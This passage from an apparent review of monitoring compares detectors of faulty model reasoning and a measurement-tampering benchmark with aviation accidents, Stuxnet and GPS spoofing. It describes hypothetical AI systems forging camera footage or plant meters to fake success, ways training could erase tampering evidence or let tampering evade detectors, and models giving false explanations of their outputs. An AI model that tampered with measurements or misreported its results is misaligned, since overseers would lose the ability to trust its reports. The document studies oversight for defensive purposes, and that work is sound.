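| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

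The best scores are optimistic, since a user would have to choose a detector without knowing which would do best. Llama also scored near chance on three other tasks, but it had not learned the faulty rule in those tests, so there was little unusual behaviour to find. Population is also an imperfect test, because the correct answer was "true" for every normal easy question and for none of the normal hard ones. Sentiment is the clearest failure, since both models had learned the faulty rule.

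A high score does not prove that a detector has found faulty reasoning either. On modular arithmetic, Mistral had barely learned to use the faulty rule, yet the detectors averaged 0.88. They may have been responding to the names or some other difference in the questions. Detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. This makes sense if they respond to how the model reaches an answer, but it means an alarm is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

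Using several detectors offered little protection. Scores from several activation-based methods had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so these methods tended to fail in the same places. Methods that estimated how much each part of the model affected its answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply combining them with activation-based methods did not improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

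### How closely the tests resemble real tampering

Roger and colleagues argue that tampering should be easier to detect than other things a model might know but not report, because failed attempts can leave evidence. If an AI forges the video from one of two cameras, the videos will disagree. If it forges both badly, at least one may look fake. They think overseers could use this evidence in any task with concrete, short-term results. For example, an AI running a power plant might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or alter the meters. Fuel records, turbine sensors and grid measurements could expose either scheme, unless the AI tampered with all of them.

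The argument depends on having measurements that would be sufficient if nobody tampered with them. Critics doubt that people can construct these for most of the important tasks they would give a very capable AI. Roger and colleagues accept that this is a problem for some tasks, such as research whose value becomes clear only when it is finished. The two sides disagree largely about what share of important tasks are like the power plant rather than the research. The benchmark cannot settle this, because it provides the measurements in advance.

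Even good measurements cover only part of the world, so the plant could generate the right amount of electricity while its AI did harm elsewhere. Evidence of tampering also does not show who was responsible. A probe might confuse an AI that protected the cameras from a hacker with one that tampered with the cameras itself.

A more direct limitation is that nobody trained an AI to tamper in these experiments. Roger and colleagues created the false successes with templates, prompts and faulty programs, none of which adapted to the detectors. If a detector's score were part of an AI's reward, training would favour any tampering that the detector missed. The results on defences for language models show how much worse a detector can perform when attacks adapt to it.

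Training could also remove the evidence that the best method needs. An AI penalised for inconsistent measurements would produce few failed attempts at tampering, leaving mostly real successes and complete deceptions. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty in a safe environment. It is not yet known whether a probe trained on those examples would recognise the original AI's tampering. Only the vault and story datasets contain evidence from failed tampering, and Roger and colleagues consider the vault programs the least realistic of the four datasets.

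### Checking the outcome directly

In the vault programs, the diamond is safe if the list contains a Diamond object, so code outside the program's control could inspect the list and make the detector unnecessary. The benchmark leaves out this check because it is meant to represent situations where no independent check is available. But when an agent changes a file or a flight reservation, an overseer can often look at the result themselves.

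A second check helps only if it can catch errors that the first one misses. In an example from the function dataset, a program should add two numbers but returns twice the first one. It passes tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and would pass any other test that adds a number to itself. A test of 1 + 2 would expose the mistake. A coding agent that misunderstood the task could easily write a program and tests that both reflect the misunderstanding.

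Asking a language model whether the task succeeded can work when people could recognise the answer themselves. Roger and colleagues expect that asking a capable model directly would solve at least some of their datasets, and they obtained the true labels for the stories this way. They do not expect it to work when the model knows something that people cannot see, because the model may answer like the human simulator. In the test where software replaced words in a model's own answer, Cetoli found no clear relation between a model's size and its ability to notice the change.

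The photograph taped over the robot's lens would also deceive a vision-language model that judged the robot's success from the same camera. A weight sensor under the diamond would be a more useful second check than the model, provided that the person who taped up the photograph could not alter the sensor too.

Adding an independent check can greatly reduce false reports of success, even if each check is mediocre. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks, and its own check accepts every real success but also 40% of failures. It will report 82 successes, of which 12, or 15%, are false. If an independent check has the same error rates, only about 5 of those 12 will pass both, and the share of false successes will fall to about 6%. But if both checks rely on the same misleading screenshot, all 12 may pass, leaving the share at 15%.

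## What accidents and deployed systems show

Accident investigators start from the harm and work back to the observations, often using flight recorder data from each sensor. Five well-known cases went wrong at different points.

| Case | What the system compared | What its designers or users assumed | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 (2008) | Three angle-of-attack readings | False readings would not recur 1.2 seconds apart | A false reading passed the filter |
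| XL Airways Germany 888T (2008) | Three angle-of-attack readings | Two sensors would not stick at the same angle | The computers relied on the two stuck sensors |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | Nothing before it acted | Pilots would quickly counter a false command | One false sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down |
| Air France 447 (2009) | Three airspeeds | Pilots could fly without a reliable airspeed | The alarm came in time, but the crew lost control |
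| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Displayed readings against normal ones | The displayed readings were live | Operators saw a recording |

The first three cases involve the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle is too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

### Qantas 72: spikes that slipped through a filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief spikes of false readings. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down so sharply that almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

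The unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, so an altitude, for example, could arrive as an angle of attack. The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid, but none of its self-tests checked for this kind of error in the air data, so it sent the false angles of attack as valid.

The flight control computers compared the three angles and, if all three agreed, used the average of the first two. If the first or second differed too much from the others, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This blocked a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and sensor 1 briefly reads 50. The average of sensors 1 and 2 is then 26 degrees, which would trigger a strong nose-down command. The median of all three would still be 2. The A330 normally uses the median for airspeed,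 but not for this measurement.

The crew knew something was wrong before the dive, because the autopilot had disconnected and warnings were appearing. But most of the warnings were false, and none indicated that the computers were about to act on a wrong angle-of-attack value. Switching off the faulty unit would have stopped the spikes. The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

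### Two stuck sensors that agreed

Taking the median of the angle-of-attack readings would not have prevented the crash of XL Airways Germany 888T, an Airbus A320 that went down off the south coast of France in November 2008, killing all seven people aboard. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the flight. According to *Information Sheet I*, a synopsis by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), both sensors stopped moving in cruise and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight.

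Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016) quotes the bureau's findings that the sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and that the aircraft gave no warning because both had stuck at almost the same time and angle.

The German BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) explains the rule for the closely related A321. The computers compare each angle with the mean of all three and reject any unit that is too far from it. As long as units 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two. Suppose the stuck sensors read 4.2 and 3.8 and the working one reads 14. The mean is 7.3, and the readings differ from it by 3.1, 3.5 and 6.7, so the working sensor looks like the faulty one. Whether or not the computers rejected sensor 3 on flight 888T, they did not use it for the stall protections.

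The crew was testing those protections, which should stop the aircraft from slowing to a stall. The captain reduced speed at about 3,000 feet and waited for them to activate. They could not activate because two sensors were stuck at an angle normal for cruising. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Airbus manual required at least 10,000 feet for this test and a plan for stopping it if the system failed. Sensor 3 set off a separate stall warning at 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recording ended.

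Another monitor had detected a discrepancy earlier. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel used from the takeoff weight. A wing at half the speed supports only a quarter of the weight if the angle, flap setting and air density stay the same, so a stuck angle reading makes a slowing aircraft seem too light. When the two estimates diverged, a display showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight. The crew missed the message, which in any case mentioned the aircraft's weight and not its sensors.

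In November 2014, the same fault caused the opposite problem on an A321 with 109 people aboard. Sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb. Stall protection activates at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and this threshold eventually fell below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected the working sensor.

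The commander stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick, and the crew had to keep pulling for almost an hour. Meanwhile, the aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to technicians on the ground, who suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection, and landed safely.

The recorder showed both sensors at constant values for more than six minutes before the descent. A working vane moves constantly in flight, so a test for unchanging readings could have raised an alarm in time, although comparing the two sensors could not.

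### One sensor at a time on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a function called MCAS used only one of them on each flight. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose if the measured angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until the crew lost control, and all 189 people aboard died.

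The Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), shows how maintenance replaced an obvious fault with one much harder to notice. The old left sensor had a circuit fault that came and went with temperature. The aircraft detected that the sensor's data was invalid and replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings with warning flags. Engineers installed another sensor the day before the accident. Its circuits passed the aircraft's electrical checks, so the computers treated its wrong angles as valid. Similarly, language-model agents noticed most error messages but had trouble with plausible wrong values.

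The aircraft was supposed to detect this and display an "AOA DISAGREE" message in flight when the two angles differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software enabled the message only for airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% had bought it, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

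A working "AOA DISAGREE" message would not have stopped MCAS, and the pilots' procedure for the message required no action. The message might have helped the engineers more, because their instructions for it required them to measure the sensor's angle. After the previous flight, they instead followed the instructions for disagreeing speeds and altitudes, which did not require that measurement.

The pilots looked for another source of information, and the first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, so the pilots could not use it to detect an error in the aircraft's data. The radar calculated speed independently, but it measured ground speed, which differs from airspeed because of the wind.

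MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, up from 0.6 in the original design, and two uncorrected movements could take the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. If a pilot moved it back with the trim switches, MCAS could act again after five seconds. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false command. The solution was to cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to find this solution, and the crew of flight 610 never found it.

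A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after its left sensor failed just after takeoff. The French bureau thought an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*. The sensors in the two crashes therefore failed for different reasons, but the same design let each faulty sensor control the aircraft.

The FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, as World of Aviation reported. Since a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong, the safe response is to leave MCAS off, which is acceptable only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

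### Air France 447: an alarm that came in time

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. According to the investigators, as reported in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the aircraft crashed because the measured speeds temporarily disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. All 228 people aboard died.

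The monitor worked as its designers intended. The A330's flight control computers reject a speed reading that is too far from the other two. If the remaining two also disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections. Ice can affect every probe, but it didn't affect them all equally and at once, so the computers could still detect the problem from the readings.

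The crew also detected the corruption. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one pilot remarked that they had lost the speeds. But the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the pilots did not carry out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The pilot at the controls raised the nose steeply, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

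Blocked probes of this kind usually recover within a minute or two, so the crew could have held a suitable pitch and engine power until the readings returned. The designers had chosen to hand control to the pilots, who had little practice in the one task they needed to perform after the alarm.

A second monitor made the situation more confusing. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the A330 treats its angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stops the stall warning. This prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow to move the vanes. During the descent, this rule stopped the warning while the aircraft was still stalled, and the warning could start again when the pilots lowered the nose and the speed rose.

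### Stuxnet: a recording of normal operation

Stuxnet, the best-known example of a replay attack outside the laboratory, was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Ralph Langner, an industrial-security analyst who examined its code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and repeated them while it interfered with the plant's valves. The control-room displays and the automatic protection logic therefore both received the recorded values.

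The operators could compare the screen with what they expected, but the recording on the screen and their expectations both came from normal operation. The corruption occurred inside the controllers, between the sensors and everything that used their readings, so more screens or operators would not have helped. A gauge that bypassed the controllers or a watermark in the plant's commands might have helped. A simple test for repeated sequences could also have exposed the recording, since the noise in real readings doesn't repeat every 21 seconds.

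Iran has not published an official investigation comparable to those of the aircraft accidents. The code shows what Stuxnet was designed to display, but not what the operators saw or suspected. They may have noticed that centrifuges were breaking unusually often and blamed poor manufacturing, without realizing that their readings were corrupted.

### Jamming and spoofing of airliners

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, but a spoofed one reports a position that may be wrong. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes a 2022 example of each. It attributes more than 230 delayed departures around Dallas to spoofing, and reports that jamming near Denver made aircraft navigation less accurate and affected onboard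 safety systems. In Dallas, pilots used ground-based navigation aids and directions from radar controllers instead of satellite navigation.

Spoofing is much more common near conflict zones. A report by a workgroup that OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, set up in 2024 estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, and that it affected 41,000 flights between mid-July and mid-August. These estimates rely on the positions that aircraft broadcast, which can suddenly jump to a place the aircraft could not have reached, so they mostly cover crude spoofing. A slow drift like the one in the yacht trial would be much harder to find in such data.

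Crews often noticed spoofing because the aircraft's clock changed, the map moved or the satellite position disagreed with the inertial one. A single receiver's RAIM cannot make these comparisons when every satellite signal is false. But a crew that notices spoofing may still not know where the aircraft is. In 2023, OPSGROUP described a Boeing 777 crew near Baghdad who had to ask the controller what time it was and where they were.

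Spoofing can also cause alarms in other systems. An airliner's terrain warning system compares its position and altitude with a map of the ground. A false position may trigger a command to pull up when the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain. The OPSGROUP workgroup reported many such warnings, some long after the aircraft had left the affected area. Crews who hear them repeatedly may ignore the system or switch it off, and it then can't protect them when the danger is real. Axelsson expected the same loss of trust in computer monitoring systems that are often wrong.

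The errors can outlast the false signals and spread to other sources. Some receivers did not recover until engineers reset them on the ground. Many inertial systems use satellite positions to correct their drift, so they can absorb a false position and keep it after the true signal returns. The observer in the tank example did the same with its faulty gauge. A crew that then compares the satellite receiver with the inertial system may find that they agree because both are wrong, or that they disagree even though the receiver is right.

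Losing a signal can be dangerous even when everyone notices the loss. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. Ryan (2026) reports in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* that the crew had told controllers they had lost GPS and asked for headings. Three other aircraft reported losing it, and a controller asked the military to stop. Investigators had not determined a probable cause by September, so it is not known whether the jamming contributed.

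GAO's audit, released that month, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined. Weak authentication in text messages to aircraft could let someone send a false message, such as one cancelling a clearance. No navigation monitor would catch this, because the aircraft's position would be correct. The US Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which include continuous monitoring for jamming and spoofing and stronger message authentication.

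### Deployed AI agents

Much less evidence of this kind exists for AI agents in everyday use. To judge whether an agent noticed a corrupted observation, an investigator needs to know what the tool returned, what was true, and what the agent did next. Public accounts often report only what the agent was asked to do and the damage that resulted.

The Gemini CLI case is more informative than most because the user described the sequence of commands, which shows that the agent did not notice the false success before it moved the files. But no independent investigator has published a reconstruction like those that follow air crashes. The corruption was also accidental, so the case provides no evidence about how deployed agents respond to deliberate forgery.

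An agent's later explanation is a poor substitute for a record of what its tools returned. In the experiments that changed words in a model's output, models often gave a confident but false reason for the change. A useful record would store the tool's original replies separately from the agent's account of them, as a flight recorder stores sensor readings separately from what the pilots remember.

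### Why the record is biased

Incident records leave out most corruptions that do no harm, whether or not anyone detected them. Suppose 1,000 corruptions occur in a year and monitors catch 950. Of the 50 they miss, 45 do no visible harm and 5 cause accidents. The accident reports describe five misses and no detections, although the monitors caught 95% of the corruptions. The monitors' manufacturer could count 950 alarms and five known misses and report a detection rate of 99.5%, because its count leaves out the 45 misses that did no visible harm.

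In the Qantas case, the same unit on the same aircraft had already produced similar spikes in September 2006, and a different unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008. Neither event caused a dive. The ATSB knew of only three such events in more than 128 million hours of operation, and the two harmless ones might have attracted little attention if the third had not injured anyone.

A successful recovery can also go largely unreported. After the crew on the previous Lion Air flight landed safely, they wrote in the maintenance log that the speeds and altitudes disagreed and that a light had come on. They did not mention the false stall warning or the repeated nose-down movements, so the next crew did not know that a colleague had already found a way to stop those movements.

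Rates based on rare accidents are uncertain even if the record is complete. The Qantas accident was the only known case of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. With one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million. The ATSB considered the design limitation to be within the range that certification allows for a hazardous failure. KNKT gives the limit as one in 10 million. Some of the plausible rates are above that limit, so the data are consistent with the ATSB's conclusion but do not establish it.

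KNKT estimated one sensor failure per million hours for the 737 MAX by dividing the fleet's sensor hours up to the accident by the one failure. But ending the count at the accident that prompted it tends to exaggerate the rate. Across all 737s, Boeing reported 25 false or genuine stall warnings around takeoff in more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to sensor failures. With two sensors per aircraft, that is about one warning per 19 million sensor hours. This rate probably understates sensor failures, since a sensor stuck at a low angle sets off no stall warning and would not be counted.

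GAO found that the FAA lacks tools to detect some kinds of GPS interference as they happen, so it can investigate them only after someone reports a problem. Crews cannot report spoofing they did not notice. Airlines' routine flight data could reveal some of these cases, but only if someone searches the data consistently. When the BFU asked how often angle-of-attack sensors had stuck on other flights, it received analyses from several sources that had used different methods, and it did not fully know what those methods were.
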